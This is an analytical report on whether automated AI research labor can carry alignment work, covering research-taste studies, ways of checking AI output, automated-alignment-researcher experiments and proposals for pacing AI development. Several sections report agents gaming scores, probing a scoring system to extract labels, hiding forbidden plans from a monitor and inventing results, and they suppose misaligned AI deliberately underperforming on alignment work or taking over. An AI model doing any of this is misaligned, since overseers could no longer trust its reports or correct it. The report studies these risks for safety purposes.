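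Two studies from November 2026 compare AI systems' choices of research direction with those of human researchers. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight language models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning project and two possible next steps. The project's authors had recommended one step, and the other came from a similar paper. Each model answered 80 questions twice, with the options in both orders. The models chose the recommended step both times on 45 to 67.5 percent of questions and the other step both times on 15 to 36 percent. On the rest, their answer changed with the order.

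Ten people who tried some of the questions chose the authors' direction 61 percent of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so Trehan and Chopra don't compare them directly with the models. As a rough comparison, counting half of each model's inconsistent answers for each side would put the models at about 59 to 67 percent on average, similar to the people. The models also tended to disagree with the authors on the same questions. On 24 of the 80 questions, at least four models consistently preferred the other direction. If a developer let copies of such models allocate its alignment labor, the same preference could shape all of that work.

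In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a more open task. They gave AI agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write over 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers people published in 2026. As a human baseline, they measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The proposals reached only 18 percent of that baseline on ideas and 26 percent on cited literature. The agents often found the problems that people went on to study, but seldom the specific approaches. Using up to 17 times as many agents did not come close to closing the gap.

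A proposal that matches no human paper could be a good idea that people overlooked. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The unmatched proposals received the lowest ratings, and the AI proposals as a group fell furthest below the human papers on expected success. This is stronger evidence of poor judgment than the mismatch alone, though it relies on experts' guesses about work that nobody has carried out. Several of the models were also small, cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best systems of late 2026 may do better.

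Other work suggests that AI systems can learn this kind of judgment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models to predict which of two ideas would score better on language-processing benchmarks. The small models did at least as well as frontier models. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on citation counts, and its judgments carried over to later papers and to fields outside its training data.

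Both methods need a record of which ideas turned out well. In alignment, benchmark scores and citations are a poor record, so an AI trained on them might learn only what alignment researchers find promising. That would still help if those researchers are mostly right. *IdeaTaste* has the same weakness because its standard is matching the human community.

AI systems could also become excellent at doing safety research before they are any good at choosing what to research. Cotra worries about this in her own field, where a funder might need to spend a billion dollars on AI labor for a few kinds of research while its staff still had to make every funding decision.

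### Checking everything or trusting the AI systems

Cotra argues that people would delay the work if they checked everything the AI systems did, but would give the systems the power to take over if they didn't, because the systems would be designing the training and tests of their own successors. She thinks the danger extends beyond alignment research. A misaligned AI would also have reason to do poor work on defenses against biological weapons, or on tools that help people think clearly enough to notice that it was misaligned.

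The delay is dangerous mainly when capabilities research doesn't have to wait too. If people had to check both kinds of research, each generation of models would arrive later and the readers would have more time for it. If there were a clear warning that AI was about to go from automating its own research to vastly surpassing people within a year, Cotra would vote to stretch that year to ten or more. With ten years instead of one, the same 600 people could read ten times as many reports during each capability step.

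She is also fairly optimistic about avoiding either extreme with early systems. Developers would combine alignment methods with control techniques (safeguards meant to prevent harm even if an AI is trying to cause it) until they had good reason to rely on the systems' work. Her plan requires a period of at least six months to a year in which AI systems are very useful for safety research but not yet uncontrollable. If they became superintelligent within days or weeks, people might not notice this period before it ended.

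### Reading only some of the work

AI reviewers could save human attention by reading every report and sending people only those that look doubtful. If they sent 5 percent, people would have 3,000 reports a year to read at a 1 percent alignment share. At a 20 percent share they would have 60,000, twice as many as 600 people could manage.

Using AI systems to review research reports assumes that they notice what a careful person would and report it honestly. That is hard to rely on if the reviewers are copies of the system that wrote the reports. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's model Astra read another's output.

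People can instead read a random sample. If a fraction f of the reports are faulty and people check n of them, then:

**chance of finding at least one faulty report = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 5 percent of reports are faulty, checking 45 gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one faulty report, and checking 90 gives a 99 percent chance. These chances are almost the same whether there are 60,000 reports or 1.2 million, so sampling is attractive when AI labor is abundant. If only one report in a thousand is faulty, a 99 percent chance requires about 4,600 checks, which would take 600 readers nearly eight weeks. These figures assume that people choose the reports at random and that faults are independent. Sampling is also unlikely to catch a single deliberate error.

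Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which sample people's understanding instead of the AI systems' errors. Independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible for it to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the company stops developing that work and holds back any release that depends on it until someone understands it. The staff don't need to know every agent's run in detail. But in the example with a 1 percent share, each of the 600 people would have to answer for 50 researcher-years of AI work a year, so a strict standard would probably force the company to produce less.

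People may also understand their work less well as they rely more on AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at finding bugs, and were not much faster on average. If the same happens in alignment research, fewer people could be able to review the growing amount of work.

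A developer could also hand research over to AI systems in stages, checking each kind closely at first and less as the systems build up a good record. If people read 300 reports of one kind and find no serious errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such reports contain one. Doing this for ten kinds of research would take 600 readers five weeks. If a new generation of models arrived every ten weeks and needed a fresh record, the readers would spend half their time on these checks.

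Staged handoff assumes that a system will work as well after people stop checking it as it did before. The version that Bowkis and colleagues outline also assumes that each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so that older systems can do the research needed to align newer ones. Staged handoff suits tasks that come in large numbers, but a developer may make only a handful of major decisions about research direction in each generation, far too few to build up a record of 300 before letting AI systems make them.

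## What experiments with automated alignment researchers have found

In 2026, several groups published experiments in which AI agents did alignment research or similar work. Most used a handful of agents for a few days, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of researchers in the estimates of AI labor. The experiments therefore can't show whether a small share of that labor would be enough, but they give evidence about each of the proposed limits.

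### Learning from a weak teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems much more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model train a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. Ideally, the strong model performs as well as if it had learned from correct labels, instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

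Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the task of finding better ways to do this. The measure of success was:

**performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)**

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that learns from the teacher and is right 75 percent of the time has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

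The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the chips. The models were small enough for each training run to take less than two hours.

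The comparison gave the agents several advantages. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. The researchers also adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whichever versions happened to do well on the test questions.

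Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the experiment, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in math and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other recovered 0.75 in math but made the coding results worse.

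A trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less successful. The method improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's account describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the best method may never have been tested at that scale. They suspect they set the trial up badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own opinion of each answer. One failed trial is weak evidence, but it was the only test of whether a method carries over to a production model, and a developer aligning successive generations of models needs methods that do.

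### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In math, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In coding, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program worked, agents ran the programs to find out. Some agents also worked out correct labels from the scoring system by submitting a set of predictions, changing one, and checking whether the score went up or down.

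When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Researchers often detect shortcuts by testing a method on data that differ from the training data, but some shortcuts in math and coding passed that test. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

The checking problem therefore affects even a task with a clear test of success. The score showed which method did best, but people had to read the methods to see whether these solved the intended problem. For now this doesn't take long. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than it would have taken to come up with them. That supports Leike's view that evaluating research is easier than producing it, at least where there is a score to start from.

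### Keeping the agents from duplicating one another

The researchers started each of the nine agents with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and recovered a little under 0.7 of the gap. This is direct evidence that copies of a model duplicate one another's work, as Trammell feared, and that a few sentences from people can reduce the duplication.

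Agents that had to follow a detailed, fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could organize their own work. Agents with this freedom often ran a small experiment to test an assumption before they started a full training run.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. They tested only nine agents, and their experiment doesn't show how many different suggestions thousands would need. They also didn't compare teams of different sizes, so the experiment gives no estimate of λ, the exponent that measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress.

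### Ten failures with known tests

Chen and colleagues asked whether agents could also fix failures that users might encounter in a released model, such as deception or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Anthropic announced the study in August 2026 as *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*. The paper's own title has "well-characterized" instead of "reliably", which is more accurate because every failure in the study already had several public benchmarks.

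For each of ten failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They shared their results and a survey of earlier research. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. Chen and colleagues then tested the method on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score it closed on each.

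They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement across all the benchmarks. A method that closes 40 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another scores 20 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give 25. A method that closes 50 percent on one and nothing on the other scores zero. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

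For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases, they also reduced the failure in conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool designed to provoke bad behavior.

The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, agents with the full setup closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap. The gains also depended on having several benchmarks. When agents optimized only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Abundant AI labor therefore helps with these problems only after someone has found several good ways to measure the failure.

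### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, at $150 an hour. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for a human idea that took all eight hours. The $960 doesn't include the cost of the agents' chips.

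The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the people had only one attempt, with no chance to see how well their method worked and revise it. The agents saw the result of every attempt and could build on one another's code.

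The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all 150 methods had a true score of 20 percent and a typical random error of three points, the best would score about 28 percent by luck. The human group may also have lacked the strongest alignment researchers, since those at leading AI companies may have had more resources and more reason to put in the effort.

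The comparison mostly shows that trying many methods can beat a single informed guess, which is useful when a trial takes half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each trial much longer. If the agents' 150 trials had taken three days each, five agents working in parallel would have needed 90 days. Adding agents would allow more trials at once, but fewer trials could build on earlier results. Chen and colleagues think this serial time limit could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

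### Whether human ideas helped the agents

In another test, agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. On problems like these, human judgment about which method to try first does not seem to limit the agents' results.

But people had already made the most important choices by picking the failures and the benchmarks, and agents in both groups had read the same survey of human research. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the test shows only whether the agents need a person to set their direction, not whether human ideas help.

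Wen's agents did much better when given different starting points, but Chen's did not. Chen's agents used a newer model, and the survey may have given them the variety that Wen's agents got from the starting points. Variety also seems to have mattered less in Chen's experiment, where the sycophancy scores kept rising even though 98 percent of the methods were versions of one approach that already dominated the literature.

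Chen's agents cheated too, and monitoring identified 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved its code. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the monitor that approved the code and the one that confirmed the cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. The true rate could be higher if copies of a model overlook the same things.

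Other researchers are building similar loops. The system in *ReSI* (2026) repeatedly updates a model's safety training and keeps only the updates that pass a fixed test. Here too, someone has to decide in advance what the test should measure.

### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions that have no numerical score to improve. The agents wrote papers answering the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, so they could not look up the answers. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

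One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was how to tell whether the data given to a model have changed since its training. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for chips.

The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering themselves, including renting chips, fixing crashes and running hundreds of experiments. The authors still clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

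The agents' first ideas were good, and both authors recognized them as similar to their own. The agents did worse at testing them. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With more than 100 hours left, it then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach would work. The author who graded the paper called this conclusion "a huge leap".

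An AI reviewer built into the agents' setup never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found most serious. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer that had rated their early drafts favorably.

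This again suggests that finding flaws is easier than fixing them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good paper.

More labor probably would not have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT‑5.6 Sol, it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with about four days left, and produced a paper with many of the same faults. All three runs were limited by the agents' judgment about which experiments were worth doing and when to start again.

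Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found no answer. The team discloses as a possible bias that some members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. The team also notes that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on questions this open.

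Other findings were encouraging. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught all five cases.

Later models may also do better. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 13 percent in March. OpenAI still lists research judgment and experiment planning among the agents' weaknesses.

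### More papers and faster chips

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied far more papers but graded them less closely. Three commercial agents wrote 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science, at about $9 each. Zhang and colleagues judged none of them good enough for a leading conference.

An AI reviewer that read only the papers rated them much more favorably. It gave the papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an average of 5.45 out of 10, close to the 5.42 it gave the average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference. Other AI reviewers, which could also see the code and results, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 4.6.

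The human inspectors checked the papers against the files and found that in 31 percent of Claude Code's papers, the text did not match the agent's own code or results. The figure was 5 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 77 percent for Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Codex had fewer mismatches partly because it attempted less. Its papers were often small pilot studies, and 41 percent had too few experiments to support a firm conclusion.

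Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers give AI-written papers more credit than people would. They report no human scores for those papers, so the evidence is indirect. The strongest evidence comes from 200 papers written by people. Human reviewers scored the accepted papers 1.52 points above the rejected ones on average, but the gap was only 0.25 points for the AI reviewer. Such a reviewer would give a developer little help in deciding which alignment reports people should read.

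AI reviewers disagreed even when they had access to the code. The strictest of the three gave the 117 papers an average score of 2.9, and the most lenient gave them an average of 5.7.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a lack of compute was limiting the agents. They had Codex repeat its work in eight areas on eight Nvidia H100 chips instead of a single, slower A6000. The large increase in computing power produced no visible improvement, and the average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Most of the drop came from one area, and a difference this small may be chance, so it doesn't show that better hardware made the papers worse.

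This is probably because Codex did not design experiments that needed more chips. An agent with better ideas could still run short of chips, so the result does not settle how well labor can replace compute in alignment research. The test also covered only one agent, and its scores came from the same AI reviewers that disagreed widely.

A larger experiment later in the year had similar results. Agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks and reviewed one another's work, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human papers without knowing which were by agents. They rated the agents' work higher for rigor (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) but lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). Given how poorly AI reviewers did in Zhang's study, neither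 difference is strong evidence by itself.

People set the general directions and budgets, and afterwards had to work out which studies deserved attention. The agents produced 78 studies a week, often on familiar topics or as small variations on existing tests.

### Who chooses the measure, and who knows the answer

Agents succeeded in these experiments when people had defined a measure of success in advance, and did poorly when the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

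This bottleneck would matter less if agents could also design the evaluations. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that agents were not good enough at locating where a research measure had been gamed. People had to supply both skills in Wen's experiment.

Anthropic hopes the weak-teacher research itself will provide a way around the problem. If agents found a method that let weak teachers train strong students well in every field, developers could use it to train AI systems to judge fuzzy tasks. Existing methods are not that general, since the best one recovered less than half of the gap in coding.

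Chen and colleagues came closest to a realistic test of one model aligning a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The early version was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 on a general index of AI ability to Sonnet 5's 156. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

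This is impressive for so little data, but the score covers only the ten failures in the study. It also came from Petri, which was an independent check in the main experiment but the measure Sonnet 5 was optimizing here. And a two-point difference on an ability index is tiny compared with the difference between people and a superintelligence.

All of these experiments tested methods on systems whose work the overseers could judge. Wen and colleagues could calculate that their agents had recovered 0.97 of the gap only because they had the correct labels. A developer training a superintelligence would not have such labels for the questions that matter most, so it could not tell whether the same method had recovered nearly all of the gap or almost none.

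## What share would suffice when the limits are combined

Giving alignment twenty times as much AI labor could make progress twenty times as fast if labor is all that alignment lacks, but it may achieve nothing if the developer can't tell good alignment research from bad. An illustrative example shows how much a larger share helps in each case.

### Four shares under four limits

Suppose a developer has one year for alignment research, and its AI systems supply 3 million researcher-years of labor in that year, as in the 2025 estimate. The developer can give alignment 1, 5, 20 or 80 percent of this labor. In each case below, only one thing limits the research.

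When labor is the limit, progress is proportional to the researcher-years spent on alignment. When compute is the limit, labor and experimental compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so neither can easily replace the other. The developer can either give alignment only the chips that come with a 1 percent share or increase them in proportion to alignment labor.

When checking is the limit, the developer uses only reports that a person has read. Its 600 readers can read 30,000 reports a year, half of what a 1 percent share produces. When serial time is the limit, the research is a single chain of steps that would take people 25 years. A tenth of that time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and AI systems do the rest 50 times as fast.

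The table compares alignment progress in each case with the progress from a 1 percent share over one year.

| | Labor is the limit | Compute is the limit, chips fixed | Compute is the limit, chips rise with labor | Checking is the limit | Serial time is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% share | 5 | 1.7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% share | 20 | 1.9 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% share | 80 | 2 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
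| 1% share for two years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1% share, people read twice as fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At an 80 percent share, AI systems would write 4.8 million reports, but people would still read only 30,000 of them. The last two columns are a little too strict, because a developer with more reports could choose better ones to read, and one with more AI researchers could try several approaches to the serial work at once. A second year doubles progress whichever limit applies.

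The figures in the labor column are too high, because AI researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.4, progress with an 80 percent share is only 5.8 times as fast as with a 1 percent share. A second year at 1 percent would then add as much progress as raising the share to 5.7 percent for one year.

If labor is the limit, we can also estimate what share would be enough. Greenblatt guessed that alignment would need 2 million researcher-years after handoff. The developer in the example would have to give alignment 67 percent of its AI labor to finish that in a year. But Greenblatt's model of a company with a 5 percent share assumes about 27 times as much total AI labor, so 2.5 percent would be enough there. Neither figure allows for AI systems improving during the year, which would lower the share needed.

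### When several limits apply

Alignment probably includes work of all four kinds. Suppose it consists of four pieces, each held back by a different limit, and each would take a year at a 1 percent share. If researchers have to do them one after another, the whole job takes four years. With a 5 percent share of both labor and chips, it takes 2.4 years, because the labor-limited piece and the compute-limited piece now take ten weeks each. A 20 percent share reduces the total to 2.1 years, and an 80 percent share to just over two.

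Most of the benefit therefore comes from the increase to 5 percent. A developer that stopped at 5 percent and doubled the speed of checking would finish in 1.9 years, sooner than one that gave alignment 80 percent and kept checking at the original speed. If researchers can work on all four pieces at once, the job takes a year at any of these shares, because the pieces limited by checking and serial time take that long anyway.

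In the example, raising the alignment share from 1 to 80 percent also slows capabilities progress, because it cuts the labor left for capabilities from 99 to 20 percent. If capabilities progress is proportional to labor, an advance that took one year now takes five. With λ at 0.4, it takes 1.9 years. A 20 percent share would delay the same advance by one to three months, and a 5 percent share by about two weeks at most. For work limited by checking or serial time, nearly all the benefit of an 80 percent share comes from the delay to capabilities.

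A developer can avoid the delay by taking the resources from its customers instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early in takeoff, cuts the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose about 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff. For the same loss to customers, the best rule Gan tested that also took compute from capabilities research lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

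These percentages come from an illustrative scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Which source of compute involves the smaller loss also depends on the company. In Gan's model, customers lose less from slowing capabilities research if they would receive under about 64 percent of the compute once development ends. The loss is also smaller for a company that already uses most of its compute for research, as one leading developer's 2026 accounts suggest it does.

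### Spending a lead on alignment

The 2023 calculation of AI labor came from a scenario in which a cautious coalition of companies or countries is some months ahead of its rivals. The coalition advances capabilities as fast as its rivals do until going further would carry a significant risk of AI takeover. It then stops advancing capabilities and puts all its effort into alignment until the rivals catch up.

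On the corrected figures, each month of lead provides 50,000 researcher-years, or 20 times all the alignment work humans did from 2018 through 2025. The AI researchers work at 15 times human speed, so a six-month lead also gives them 7.5 years of serial thinking. That would be enough for many problems, but one of the 25-year pieces in Soares's model would take at least 20 months.

The plan greatly relieves the shortage of labor, and alignment doesn't have to keep pace with capabilities while they stand still. Checking is still a problem, because 600 people could read only 2.5 percent of the reports in six months. The scenario's author warned that the limited speed and number of human supervisors could dramatically reduce the progress AI systems make. In one of his examples, AI systems write huge programs in programming languages they invented, and a person has to decide whether one line creates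 a security flaw.

The length of the lead depends on whether one company stops or the whole United States does. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and methods. A single company would probably have much less time. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expected the top few companies to be within about a month of one another when AI systems start to automate much of AI research.

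To carry out the plan, the coalition must first build dangerous technology quickly enough to stay ahead, then give up the advantage. If someone steals its models, it loses its whole lead and will mainly have helped less careful developers. Keeping the models secret is also expensive, since the coalition may need to sell access to them to pay for training. It also has to stop at the right moment. If it stops too early, its AI researchers will be weaker than they could have been, and if it stops too late, those AIs may already be able to take over.

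### Redirecting labor without a full stop

Cotra thinks developers can choose how much AI labor goes into making AI systems better and more numerous. By default, she expects nearly all of it to go there. A full pause would reduce that share to zero, and developers could choose any level in between. They would use the remaining AI labor for protective work, which includes alignment but also defenses against biological weapons and better policymaking.

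She prefers slow progress to a long pause followed by a sudden jump. Small advances would let people learn from each new generation, and developers could aim for systems that are much better at protective work but still controllable. After a clear warning, she would want developers to stretch a one-year takeoff to ten years. The serial work in the example would then need less than a third of that time, and people would have longer to check results.

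If developers redirect enough labor and slow down enough, the plan relieves the limits on labor, human attention and serial time. Its main drawback is the risk of falling behind competitors. Cotra noted that companies had not said what fraction of their human or AI labor they would give to safety when the time came. An agreement between companies to devote half their compute to safety would probably break antitrust law, and a legal requirement would need regulators with enough technical knowledge to judge what counts as safety research. Since large companies rarely change direction suddenly, she would like them to raise safety's share gradually as AI systems improve.

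Outside organizations could also buy AI labor for alignment, which would add to the total without changing a developer's own share. But a company that was far ahead might keep its best models to itself, or charge far more than a charity could pay. Cotra suggested that funders prepare by owning chips or stock in companies that would profit if chips became more expensive.

Extra time helps much less if the AI systems won't work on alignment. Cotra raised the possibility that misaligned systems would work on capabilities but deliberately hold back on alignment, leaving that research to people. If the alignment field stayed at its 2025 size of about 600 people, it would do about 6,000 researcher-years of work in ten years. That is more than twice what it did from 2018 through 2025, but only a fifth of what 1 percent of automated research labor would supply in one year.

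### Thresholds and minimum shares

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, responded in August with a proposal for what pacing should mean. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute from that research into safety research, making society more resilient, or spreading existing AI more widely.

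The proposal could relieve shortages of both labor and compute, and slowing the riskiest research would give people more time to check results. The benefit to alignment research depends on where the freed resources go. A company could satisfy the rule by using them to serve more customers, which would delay dangerous systems but add nothing to alignment research. The think tank leaves open which activities to slow, how best to divide the freed resources, and how long policymakers would have to act.

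The downsides of pacing include slower progress toward new medicines and other benefits of advanced AI, although the institute thinks the frontier could still advance much faster than it does today. In a shorter version of the proposal in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly.

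In its response to the same open letter, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies eventually use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capabilities. If they divided research labor in the same way, alignment could keep pace even if each advance needed five times as much work in alignment as in capabilities. However, the project assumes that some of the safety work would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capabilities research would. Counting that contribution as capabilities research lowers the ratio from 5 to 2.5.

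Someone has to check that companies don't relabel capabilities research as safety. The project would make them publish their safety results and most of the code, so that any capabilities advance would help competitors too. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise once the rules worked. But a company that has to publish its code may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to its newest systems.

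The AI Futures Project also argues that fixed shares would delay AI progress at the wrong time, because most of the delay would come while AI systems were still fairly weak. The project would rather slow down later, when the risk is higher and more capable AI researchers could get more done each month. In Gan's model, by contrast, early safety research is more valuable because it protects against every later danger. But the project expects safety research to become much more productive as AI improves, which could reverse Gan's conclusion.

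Another of the project's proposals would restrict companies to models at least nine months old for AI research, ideally with an exception for safety research. With that exception, alignment would have better automated researchers than capabilities would, even if its share stayed the same. This would ease the labor limit without reallocating any chips, but auditors would have to tell which kind of research each model was doing.

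The project's preferred rule would limit risk, for example to a 1 percent chance per month that a company causes an existential catastrophe. Outside assessors would estimate the risk, and a company could advance quickly whenever it had good evidence of safety. The rule could allow as much time as alignment requires, but it depends on the kind of overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues think may be unreliable. If the assessors miss the same problems as the researchers, they may approve a dangerous system.

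### A slower frontier for a year or two

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more general appeal for government regulation and a slowdown across the industry, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that companies would pace AI safely on their own. President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI's risks "a hoax".

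Amodei argued that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. That would ease the limits of serial time and human attention. In the worked example, the 25-year chain takes just under three years, so one year of takeoff plus two extra years would be barely enough. In those two extra years, 600 people could read another 60,000 reports. The drawbacks are that everyone waits longer for better AI, and any country or company that refuses to slow down gains ground.

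Extra time reduces risk only if researchers use it productively. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how productive they would have to be if takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and a regulator allows up to a year's delay. To meet a limit on monthly risk, safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. With all of the company's compute, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

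The regulator allows 30 months, so the plan can work only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumed. Even 57 percent may not be enough, because the company needs some of its compute to develop the system. Gan derived the assumed productivity from the AI Futures Project's guesses about risk, and nobody has measured the real figure. In his model, safety progress depends on the share of compute rather than the amount, so extra months matter more than they would if researchers could make full use of a growing supply of chips.

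A delay could later let a company devote a large share of its compute to alignment while giving up much less other work. In the scenario, the company's compute quadruples every year. If it works only on safety for a year, it can then develop capabilities at the original pace with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50. If it also goes back to serving customers with 45 percent, it has 42.5 percent left for safety, up from 5 percent at the start. This works only if the chip supply keeps growing during the pause, which is doubtful if investors were paying for those chips because they expected better models soon.

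### Whether developers have promised a share

As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have committed a stated share of its AI labor or compute to alignment, more than three years after OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. Anthropic's figures of 6 and 12 percent for safety describe one week in July and are not a commitment for later weeks. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that the company classified compute as capabilities when it helped safety and capabilities equally, so the figures may be too low. Anthropic says it expects its numbers would change if companies coordinated on pace.

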